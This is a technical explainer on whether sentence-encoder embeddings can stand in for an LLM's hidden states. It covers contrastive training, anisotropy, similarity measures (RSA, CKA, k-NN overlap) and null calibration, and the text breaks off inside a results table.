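# Whether sentence-encoder embeddings can stand in for the internal representations of large language models

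## Sentence vectors, hidden states and the claim that one can replace the other

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so search engines use encoders to find passages related to a query. A large language model (LLM), such as Llama or GPT-4o, also turns text into vectors, but it produces many of them for each text and uses them to predict the next word.

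Researchers who want to know how an LLM represents a set of texts often use a sentence encoder as a proxy. They run the texts through the encoder and draw conclusions about the LLM from the distances between the resulting embeddings, rather than from the LLM's own hidden states. Whether this is sound depends partly on how each kind of vector is produced and partly on what the researcher wants to conclude.

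### One sentence through an encoder

Given the sentence "The museum closes at five on Sundays," the encoder splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, then revises these vectors in a series of layers. In every layer, self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "closes" comes to reflect a museum closing rather than a business deal closing. Pooling then combines the final token vectors into one, for example by averaging them, and many encoders rescale the result to length 1. Durstewitz (2026) points out in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* that the individual entries of such a vector have no direct interpretation. The meaning lies in directions and in how near one text's vector is to another's.

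The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$. The value runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). If both vectors have length 1, the denominator drops out.

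Nothing in the architecture makes cosine follow meaning; contrastive training does that. The trainer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjusts the network so that the vectors of each pair move together while those of unmatched texts move apart. A standard loss for pair $i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau\big)}$$

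Here $u_i$ is the vector of the first text, $v_i$ is the vector of its match, and the other $v_j$ are the vectors of other texts' matches in the batch, which serve as wrong answers. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in cosine similarity. At $\tau=0.07$, if the match's cosine similarity is 0.3 higher than a wrong answer's, its term in the denominator is about 73 times as large. The loss approaches zero as the match's term dominates the denominator.

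This form is called InfoNCE. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, traces it from contrastive predictive coding through the image-and-text model CLIP, and also cites Sentence-BERT, an early sentence encoder that learned from pairs. Mantha's own version, which scores the options of medical exam questions, adds "hard negatives" (plausible wrong answers) to the denominator. It also leaves out some answers that the plain loss would treat as wrong. In the training data, 64.5% of the questions shared their correct answer with at least one other question, so the plain loss would have pushed many questions away from a correct answer.

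An encoder therefore learns what counts as "similar" from its training pairs. The absolute value of a cosine is less informative than it seems, because adding 0.2 to every cosine in the batch would not change the loss. Training determines which texts are nearer than others, and a cosine of 0.7 from one encoder may not indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.7 from another.

### The same sentence through a language model

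Most current LLMs are decoder-only transformers. They too start from tokens and pass them through layers, but each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. At "museum" the model has no access to "Sundays". Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds its output to what was already there:

$$h_t^{(\ell)}=h_t^{(\ell-1)}+\Delta_t^{(\ell)}$$

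where $\Delta_t^{(\ell)}$ is what layer $\ell$ computes from positions 1 to $t$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position a hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state at each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and its basic training rewards it for getting that prediction right.

So there is no single vector for the museum sentence. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If the sentence comes to eight tokens, the model produces 288 hidden states, or about 1.2 million numbers. A small encoder returns 384. Anyone who wants to compare the two must first choose a layer and then pool over positions, for instance with the plain average

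$$e^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t^{(\ell)}$$

for a text of $T$ tokens, or by keeping only the last position, which is the one that has had access to the whole text.

Representing a word by an LLM's hidden states requires many choices. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, studied how eight LLMs of 28 to 42 layers represent 5,000 common nouns. They read the residual stream after every layer and, where the model had split a word into several tokens, averaged over those tokens. In one of four variants, they also averaged over 50 sentences containing the word. They subtracted the mean vector before taking cosines to counter anisotropy, the crowding of hidden states around a common direction.

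Another problem with the last position is that its hidden state is trained to predict what comes next and, as Mantha notes, not to summarise the sentence. Training therefore does little to separate two texts there if they differ in meaning but call for similar continuations. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that hidden states are the wrong place to look for sentence meaning, and that the "value" vectors which self-attention passes between tokens capture it more directly.

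Researchers often test what a vector contains with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the vectors while the network that produced them stays frozen. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) describes an example on sentence encoders. A linear regression with a penalty on large weights learns from 5,062 sentence vectors to predict the number of propositions in each sentence. Cross-validation within the training set determines the penalty, and the reported score comes from 539 held-out sentences. The same method works on hidden states. A successful probe there shows that the hidden states contain the property in a form the probe can extract, but not that the LLM uses it.

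### Why researchers reach for the encoder

Researchers use sentence embeddings in place of hidden states partly because they take less compute to produce. The encoder bge-small-en-v1.5 has 33 million parameters, about 250 times fewer than Qwen3-8B, and accepts up to 512 tokens at a time. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) used it to pick out texts by impostor agents, and the whole set of runs took about an hour on an ordinary processor. An encoder is also convenient because it returns one vector per text, so researchers don't have to choose a layer or a pooling method. And for many of the LLMs people most want to study, researchers can't get the hidden states at all, because the companies that run the models sell access to the outputs but don't release the activations.

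In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) try to identify which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of a closed model's response. Their method splits the prompt and response into sentences, encodes each with a frozen Sentence-BERT model, and trains a surrogate network on the resulting vectors to score real prompt-response pairs as more compatible than mismatched ones. A second network then uses those scores to pick out the influential prompt sentences. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational attribution and do not present it as a causal account.

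Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) probably make the boldest use of the idea in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, where they explicitly use the term "proxy embeddings". They asked LLMs whether statements drawn from knowledge graphs were true, recorded which ones each model got right, and fitted a linear layer on encoder vectors to predict this for new statements. On facts from DBpedia, the better encoders reached around 90% accuracy for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while always guessing the more common outcome scored between 67% and 83%, depending on the LLM and how they prompted it. On a second knowledge graph, YAGO, the best encoder for each LLM reached only 60% to 74%, compared with 51% to 68% for the constant guess. Every encoder failed for Llama-3.3-70B.

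Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) used a sentence encoder in *Where to Steer* even though they worked with open models. Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, and the best layer for doing so varies from prompt to prompt. They trained a small network to predict that layer from a vector of the prompt, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large worked better as input than the LLM's own first-layer vectors. A standard steering method had a stronger effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat at the predicted layers than at one fixed layer (1.50 against 1.26 on their measure), even though the predictor was only moderately accurate. However, the comparison favours the encoder, because a first-layer state has taken in very little context and the comparison did not include later layers.

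Some researchers reject this substitution. In *HAMMER*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between training problems to arrange them in a varied sequence for an LLM's reinforcement learning. They used averages of the model's own hidden states because they reasoned that an external encoder may not align with the model's internal representations.

### Four meanings of "valid proxy"

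Yang and colleagues could be right and Sharma and colleagues could still have a useful tool, because calling something a "valid proxy" can mean at least four different things.

1. The encoder and the LLM give the same similarity structure: texts that are close together in one representation are close together in the other.
2. A learned map, meaning a function fitted on example texts, can compute one kind of vector from the other.
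3. Both kinds of vector predict the same outcomes, such as which questions the LLM will answer correctly.
4. The encoder reveals something about this particular LLM, over and above what holds for any model that reads the same text.

A study that establishes one of these claims still needs separate evidence for the next.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) uses linear CKA to compare the similarity structure of vectors from commercial embedding services and locally run LLMs. Linear CKA scores from 0 to 1 how closely two sets of vectors match in their pattern of inner products. Rotating or uniformly scaling one set does not change the score. If the match were perfect, a rotation and a change of scale would map one set onto the other after centering. But real agreement is partial, and a partial score does not show which pairs of texts produced it. If the texts fall into ten topics, for example, two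 representations can score fairly high by agreeing on which texts share a topic, yet arrange the texts within each topic in unrelated ways. A simple map between them may then recover the topic and little more.

A good map between two spaces does not imply that they share a structure. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first entry of each by ten gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. This map is simple and exactly reversible, but it makes two vectors that looked unrelated look nearly identical. So even when a map between encoder embeddings and hidden states fits well, cosines between the embeddings may be very different from cosines between the hidden states.

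Researchers usually judge a map from sentence embeddings to hidden states by its average error, but a map with a low average error can still miss information that affects what the LLM does. For example, a map might recover 95% of the variation in the hidden states while the LLM's choice between answering and refusing depends on a direction in the remaining 5%.

Predicting the same outcomes is weak evidence about a model's internal representations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a predictor that used hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B in place of encoder vectors. On the DBpedia facts, this predictor reached 73% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's own answers, while the encoder NV-Embed reached 82%. Since the hidden states are the model's own internal representations, closer resemblance to them can hardly explain the encoder's higher score. Either the hidden-state predictor, which used the best of three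 layers, extracted the relevant information poorly, or the encoder picked up cues in the text (how famous the person is, what kind of relation the fact states) that correlate with the model's successes for other reasons. The paper nevertheless treats its results as informative about how LLMs represent facts, a stronger conclusion than the prediction scores support. It also lists as a limitation that GPT-written material, or the LLM architecture itself, may have influenced the encoders, some of which began as LLMs.

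The claim about a particular model is the hardest to support, however good the encoder is, because an encoder returns the same numbers for the museum sentence in a study of Llama as in a study of GPT-4o. Any conclusion drawn from those numbers alone applies equally to both models. Information about a specific LLM has to come from another source. In the studies by Sharma and by Rezaee and their colleagues, that source is the LLM's recorded answers, on which they trained their predictors. Durstewitz proposes collecting an LLM's responses to a word and encoding those, much as one would encode people's. The resulting vectors do depend on the model, but they describe what it wrote. Inferring an inner concept from them requires a further assumption, which the same framework also makes for human respondents.

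Schiekiera and colleagues show what kind of evidence would support the stronger claim. They used an LLM's own behaviour in word-association tasks as the stand-in, and tested whether it could predict similarities between the model's hidden states for words left out of the fitting. Their baseline was a prediction from the consensus of all the other LLMs' hidden states. Behaviour improved on this baseline, especially in a task where the model had to choose related words from a list. Without such a baseline, a high correlation between a stand-in and an LLM may reflect only what all language models share.

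### The same text, arranged differently

One version of the proxy claim is trivially true because the encoder and the LLM compute their vectors from the same text. If the encoder's vector preserved the text completely, a sufficiently complex function could rebuild the text from the vector, run the LLM on it and return every hidden state exactly. Such a map would exist for any text-preserving encoder and any LLM, so the informative result is how simple the map can be while still recovering the hidden states.

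The supposition has some basis. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews several methods that reconstruct sentences from their encoder vectors. One trains a language model to do so directly, and another repeatedly rewrites a rough guess, using the target vector as a guide. But encoders do lose some information. In the test on impostor agents, word-frequency features scored 0.993, while bge-small's vectors scored 0.814. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* attributes the difference to wording cues that a general-purpose encoder compresses away.

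Cosine similarity may miss information even when the vectors retain it. On Mantha's exam questions, choosing the option whose LLM vector had the highest cosine similarity to the question's gave 34% accuracy for Qwen3-8B, compared with 25% by chance, when each text was wrapped in a prompt asking for a one-word summary. Adding two small trained networks on top of the same frozen vectors raised accuracy to 46%. Some of the gain may come from medical knowledge that the networks learned from 134,000 training questions. But accuracy fell back to chance when Mantha paired questions with other questions' options, so the networks were using information in the question vectors, much of which raw cosine similarity had missed.

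*Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that LLMs with at least 8 billion parameters can reproduce an entire text from a single vector fitted to that text, without changing the model's weights. The paper left to future work getting the same model to use that vector for other tasks, such as answering a question about the text.

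## Choosing the hidden state and the similarity measure

To compare Qwen3-8B with an encoder on the museum sentence, a researcher has to choose a layer and a pooling method, and decide whether to put a prompt around the sentence, whether to correct the vectors afterwards, and which of several scores to compute. These choices matter a good deal, because the texts that count as similar can differ more between two layers of one LLM than between two LLMs from different companies.

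### Layer, position and prompt

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) fed 2,048 web texts to 24 open-weight LLMs. At each layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours by the cosine similarity of hidden states. For a notice about ice-climbing training, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common, but layer 10 shared seven of its ten with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40. Across the 24 models, layers at similar relative depths tended to share neighbours, while layers far apart in one model did not.

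"The similarity structure of Llama" is not well defined without specifying a layer. The last layer is the conventional choice and requires no search, but its vectors are used to predict the next word. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that middle layers often work better as general descriptions of a text. The safest option is probably to report results for every layer, since an encoder could match some layers well and others badly.

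Wolfram and Schein used the hidden state at the last token, the only position with access to the whole text. In their example, many of the neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and Wolfram and Schein suggest that mentions of Twitter may dominate the activations there. A researcher who used those vectors to measure topic would partly be measuring how web articles end.

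Averaging over all positions gives a closing phrase less weight, but it also includes early positions, which had access to very little of the text. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so texts that open with the same token all have the same vector included in their averages. Averaging also doesn't remove extreme values. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work that found single dimensions of LLM activations with magnitudes in the thousands. If one token out of eight has a value of 2,000 in some dimension and the other seven values are not negative, the average is at least 250.

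Researchers can make the last position more useful by prompting for a summary, as Mantha did. But the researcher's prompt also affects which layers show the most agreement. Schiekiera and colleagues found that hidden states agreed best with the LLM's choices of related words at early to middle layers when prompts focused on a word's meaning, but at later layers when they averaged over many natural sentences.

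Even a short fixed prefix can change how similar embeddings appear. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, ran 13 configurations of encoders and LLMs on clinical documents and measured the average cosine between random pairs. The encoder Nomic-embed-text averaged below 0.65 without its recommended prefixes and above 0.65 with them. By contrast, E5-Mistral-7B, an LLM retrained for retrieval, averaged below 0.65 with its instruction and last-token pooling, and above 0.65 with no instruction and average pooling. Because the instruction and the pooling method changed together for E5-Mistral-7B, their effects can't be separated.

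### Anisotropy and what to do about it

High average cosines between unrelated texts are a sign of anisotropy. A small example shows how they arise. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), and

$$\cos=\frac{11\cdot 10+10\cdot 11}{\sqrt{221}\,\sqrt{221}}=\frac{220}{221}\approx 0.995$$

The difference between the two vectors hasn't changed, so the Euclidean distance between them is still $\sqrt 2$. But the component they share is now so large that the angle between them is almost zero.

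Subtracting their mean, (10.5, 10.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The cosine distinguishes the vectors again, but it is −1 rather than the original 0. Centering makes any two distinct vectors point in opposite directions, because their mean lies halfway between them. With thousands of varied texts, the mean is a much better estimate of the shared component, but it still depends on the sample. If every text is about museums, centering removes much of what "museum" contributes to the vectors. Estimating the mean on a broader set of texts can avoid this.

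In real models, a few outlier dimensions often account for most of the shared component. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured this in XLNet, an early transformer. In the final layer, one dimension had an average value of 180.0, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the other 767 dimensions contained only noise of that size, the cosine between two unrelated tokens would be about 0.99. In layers 10 and 11, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the expected cosine between random tokens. The paper concludes that anisotropy comes from cosine's sensitivity to a few dimensions and is not a property of the whole space.

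These dimensions may have little to do with meaning. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked them, in the early models BERT and RoBERTa, to how often a token appears in the training text. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in BERT, where cosine understates how similar people judge frequent words to be. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* removed the outlier dimensions from the embeddings of nineteen sentence encoders and found that these dimensions drive the gap between cosine and rank-based measures.

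The severity of the problem depends on the model and on the choices above. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found an average cosine of around 0.2 between the last hidden states of different prompts in Llama and Mistral models, but around 0.8 in Pythia. Mikkelsen, however, found more than 0.65 in BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral. BioMistral's extra training may explain part of the gap, but Mikkelsen also averaged over tokens and used only clinical documents, which resemble one another more than a mixed set of prompts does. A published anisotropy figure for a model is therefore a poor predictor of how anisotropic its vectors will be in another study.

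Centering is the mildest correction and the easiest to justify. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, which stops a dimension with a wide spread from dominating. Another option is to remove the few directions along which the vectors vary most, assuming they carry little meaning. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) makes that assumption about hidden states and tests at each layer whether cosine, Euclidean distance and a whitened distance put texts in the expected order of similarity, before and after the removal. That design is worth copying because it shows how far a finding depends on the correction.

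Whitening is the strongest of these corrections. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated:

$$z_i=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x_i-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. This can bring out differences hidden beneath a few dominant directions, but it also amplifies directions that contain only noise. With too few texts it destroys the similarity structure altogether. A set of 1,000 texts varies along at most 999 directions. If a researcher whitens 4,096-dimensional hidden states fully on those texts alone, every pair ends up with the same cosine, −1/999. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant to the variances or by estimating $\Sigma$ on many more texts.

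Mikkelsen's results suggest that whitening affects encoders and ordinary LLMs differently. Each model had to find the one correct document for each query among 100. Its score was the average of 1 divided by that document's rank, counting zero if the document fell outside the top ten. Whitening raised the score by 0.066 to 0.304 for models without retrieval training and lowered it by 0.021 to 0.051 for models with it. The benchmark is small and measures search rather than agreement between representations. Still, the results are a reason not to whiten both sides by default, because whitening that improves the LLM's vectors may damage the encoder's.

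### Cosine or distance

Euclidean distance is unaffected by a shared component, so it may look like a simple way around anisotropy. But it depends on the lengths of the vectors. If two vectors both have length $r$,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert=r\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(u,v))}$$

so if both become five times as long at the same angle, the distance between them also grows fivefold.

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured distances between the hidden states of different prompts at each layer. Raw Euclidean distances generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens alike, mainly because the vectors grew longer. Differences in meaning and topic became visible only when the study centered the vectors and then used cosine similarity. *Rethinking Intrinsic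 Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found that distances rose across the layers while average cosines stayed roughly level, which is consistent with longer vectors causing the rise. Someone who looked only at raw distances might conclude that an LLM gradually separates texts by meaning, even though random tokens spread out too.

The angle between two hidden states is also related to how similar the LLM's next-token predictions are. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of hidden states with the probabilities the model assigned to the next token. For pairs of different tokens in the late layers of three models, smaller angles went with more similar predictions, while Euclidean distance was largely unrelated to prediction similarity. This fits the architecture of most LLMs, which rescale the final hidden state to a standard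 size before computing the probabilities.

Still, a cosine can be arbitrary if training never constrained it. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple model that recommender systems use. Given a table $X$ of which users chose which items, the model learns two matrices $A$ and $B$ by minimising

$$\lVert X-XAB^\top\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2$$

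where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rows of $XA$ are the user vectors and the rows of $B$ the item vectors, and their dot products are the predictions. Only the product $AB^\top$ appears in the loss. So one can stretch the columns of $A$ by any diagonal matrix $D$ and shrink those of $B$ to match, since

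$$(AD)(D^{-1}B^\top)=AB^\top$$

The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change. In the extreme case, where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of $D$ gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that, for the same fitted model, several reasonable choices of $D$ produced very different patterns of item similarity.

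The problem depends on the training objective. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines measure meaning well. They suggest training on cosine directly, or projecting the vectors back into the original data space before comparing them. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but their proof covers only linear models.

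Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from measuring angles that the training objective did not constrain. Bouhsine argues that if training keeps every vector at length 1, stretching by $D$ is impossible because it would change the lengths. However, Bouhsine overlooks an exception in the proof. The vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ have length 1 and cosine 0. Multiplying their first entries by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second entries by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. This works only when the squared entries of all the vectors fit a special pattern, which is very unlikely for a large and varied set of texts, so Bouhsine's conclusion still holds in practice.

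The exchange suggests treating encoders and LLMs differently. Contrastive training computes its loss from cosines, so the angles between an encoder's embeddings at least reflect what it learned to do. An LLM's basic training never compares the hidden states of two texts, and Bouhsine concedes that rescaling vectors to length 1 after such training does not remove existing distortions. The cosine between two hidden states is still a useful description, especially after centering, but it does not necessarily measure similarity of meaning. Cosine can mislead even among encoders. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared three variants of sentence embeddings and found that their geometry did not predict how well they performed on various tasks.

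### Three scores for agreement

An encoder's vectors and an LLM's usually have different numbers of entries, so the cosine between them cannot be computed directly. The usual solution is to compare how each representation relates the texts to one another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives formulas for the three scores that matter most here. In each, $x_i$ is the vector of text $i$ in one representation, $y_i$ is its vector in the other, and $n$ is the number of texts.

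RSA ranks all pairs of texts by dissimilarity in each representation and correlates the two rankings:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho_S\Big(\{\delta(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\;\{\delta(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a dissimilarity such as 1 minus the cosine, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, for $m$ pairs whose ranks differ by $d$,

$$\rho_S=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Take four sentences:

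- A: "The museum closes at five on Sundays."
- B: "You can't visit the gallery after 5 p.m. on a Sunday."
- C: "The bakery closes at five on Sundays."
- D: "Interest rates rose again in March."

They form six pairs. Both the sentences and the cosines below are invented, and rank 1 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | Encoder cosine | Rank | LLM cosine | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.85 | 1 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
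| A–C | 0.70 | 2 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 0.55 | 3 | 0.91 | 3 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.15 | 4 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| B–D | 0.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 4 | 1 |
| A–D | 0.10 | 6 | 0.86 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so RSA is $1-24/210\approx 0.89$. The LLM's cosines all lie between 0.86 and 0.97, but this narrow range doesn't lower the score because RSA uses only their order. Anisotropy can still lower RSA if it changes that order. The high score also hides the most interesting disagreement, which is that the encoder puts the museum sentence closest to its paraphrase, while the LLM puts it closest to the sentence with nearly the same wording.

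Linear CKA uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. If $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the two tables of vectors, one row per text, after centering,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c\rVert_F\;\lVert Y_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum, over all pairs of texts, of their inner product in one representation times their inner product in the other. Pairs with large inner products therefore dominate the score. Centering removes an outlier dimension's mean, but a dimension that varies a lot from text to text can still determine most of the result.

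Mutual k-NN overlap takes only near neighbours into account. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ texts nearest to text $i$ in each representation,

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

In the invented example with $k=1$, the two representations agree on the nearest neighbour of B and of C, but not of A or D. The overlap is therefore 0.5, while the RSA is 0.89.

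All three scores stay the same if someone rotates one representation or multiplies all its vectors by the same positive number. Other changes affect them differently:

| Change to one representation | RSA with cosine | Linear CKA | k-NN overlap with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to every text | can change | no change | can change |
| Rescale each text's vector by its own positive factor | no change | can change | no change |
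| Stretch one dimension | can change | can change | can change |
| Rearrange distant groups, keeping each text's nearest neighbours | can change | can change | no change |

RSA and linear CKA can both be high while k-NN overlap is low. This happens in the earlier example with ten topics because most pairs of texts come from different topics. The opposite can also happen. Suppose one representation places customer reviews along a straight line from delighted to furious, and another bends that line into an almost closed ring. Nearly every review keeps its neighbours, so the overlap is high, but the two ends of the line are far apart in one representation and close together in the other. k-NN overlap is the most relevant measure for using an encoder to find similar texts, while RSA or linear CKA is more relevant to claims about how broad topics relate to one another.

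### How much agreement chance produces

An RSA of 0.89 is weak evidence of similarity when it is computed on only four sentences. Of the 24 ways to assign the LLM's four vectors to the four sentences, three, including the correct one, give an RSA at least that high. A random assignment would therefore reach that score one time in eight.

Gröger and colleagues used a method based on this kind of shuffling to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Some of the evidence came from similarity scores that rose with model size. Gröger and colleagues show that such scores can rise because the networks are wider or deeper, even if their real agreement doesn't increase.

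Width matters because vectors with many dimensions leave room for accidental correlations. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, equal variance in all directions and no correlation between dimensions, the expected size of the squared cross-covariance is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \tilde C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1},\qquad \tilde C=\frac{X_c^\top Y_c}{n-1}$$

This is the numerator of linear CKA, up to a factor that cancels. Working out the denominator in the same way gives a rough chance level for vectors of 384 and 4,096 dimensions, the widths of a small encoder and of Qwen3-8B. Pure noise would score about 0.47 with 1,000 texts and about 0.10 with 10,000. Real vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower, but a linear CKA of 0.4 from 1,000 texts means little until someone has measured that level.

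Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured linear CKA approaches 1 as the vectors grow wider and the number of texts stays fixed, even when the two representations share a signal that would give a score of, say, 0.25 with unlimited data. Mutual k-NN overlap has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is about 0.005 for Wolfram and Schein's ten neighbours among 2,048 texts. RSA's chance level also stayed near zero in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

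Comparing many layers and reporting the best match inflates all three scores, more so for deeper networks because they have more layers to try. The expected maximum of $M$ chance scores can exceed their mean by an amount that grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Searching over the other choices in this section has the same effect. Trying 36 layers with three pooling methods and two prompts produces 216 scores, and the highest will overstate the similarity.

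The remedy, null calibration, starts by shuffling which text goes with which vector in one of the representations and recomputing the score. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. They sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value near the 95th percentile as a threshold $\tau$ (with 200 shuffles, the 191st of 201 values). The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

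For instance, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.48 becomes 0.23. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the study reports the best of many layers, the researcher must apply the same reordering to all layers in each shuffle and record the highest score across them. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result. The same procedure can cover pooling methods and prompts, provided the researcher includes every variant they tried.

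Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA whose formula corrects for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For mutual k-NN overlap with ten neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Results for video models were similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which capable networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

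The tendency of global agreement to increase with capability largely disappeared, but all 204 model pairs still agreed more than chance on both kinds of score. The claim that networks agree on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near, rests mostly on a version of CKA that gives weight only to extremely close pairs of inputs. Almost no pairs may count at that setting, which would leave little to compare, and agreement reappeared at a somewhat wider one. The experiments compared language models with vision models, so they don't measure how well a text encoder matches an LLM, although the warnings about width and depth apply there too.

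Two models that process the same texts can also easily score above a shuffled baseline. If the texts fall into topics, a full shuffle pairs texts from different topics, so any two representations that separate sport from finance will score higher than the baseline. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need shuffles that preserve the grouping. Shuffling only within topics tests whether the encoder and the LLM agree on anything finer than the topic.

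## How closely the two similarity structures agree

Schiekiera and colleagues made some of the most detailed measurements. They compared the hidden states of eight LLMs with several possible stand-ins, including BERT, an early transformer that many sentence encoders build on but that was not itself trained as one. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) did test trained sentence encoders, but correlated the models' similarities only for single words. Neither study compared an encoder with an LLM's layers on whole sentences, which are what researchers usually embed. Anyone who wants a figure for sentences has to extrapolate from these results or measure it on their own texts.

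### Eight language models and five references

Schiekiera and colleagues placed each of their 5,000 nouns in four settings. In the first, they averaged the noun's hidden states over 50 web sentences. The other three were fixed prompts, consisting of a question about the word's meaning and the instructions for two word-association tasks. At every layer, they correlated the cosine similarities between nouns with five other sets of similarities, using 500,000 sampled pairs. This is RSA with Pearson's correlation, which uses the similarity values rather than their ranks.

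Two of the five references came from the LLM's own answers. In the forced-choice task, the model received a noun with up to 16 others and had to pick the two most closely related. After 313 trials, each noun had appeared once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model listed five words associated with each noun, 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if the model responded to them in similar ways.

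FastText, the third reference, gives each word a single static vector regardless of context. For BERT, the researchers put each noun into a short frame beginning "This is a" and averaged the final-layer vectors of its tokens. The last reference, a consensus of the other seven LLMs, was the average cosine between two nouns across all their layers, in the same setting as the target model.

| Reference | Mean correlation | Overlap, 5 nearest nouns | Overlap, 200 nearest nouns |
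|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other LLMs | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
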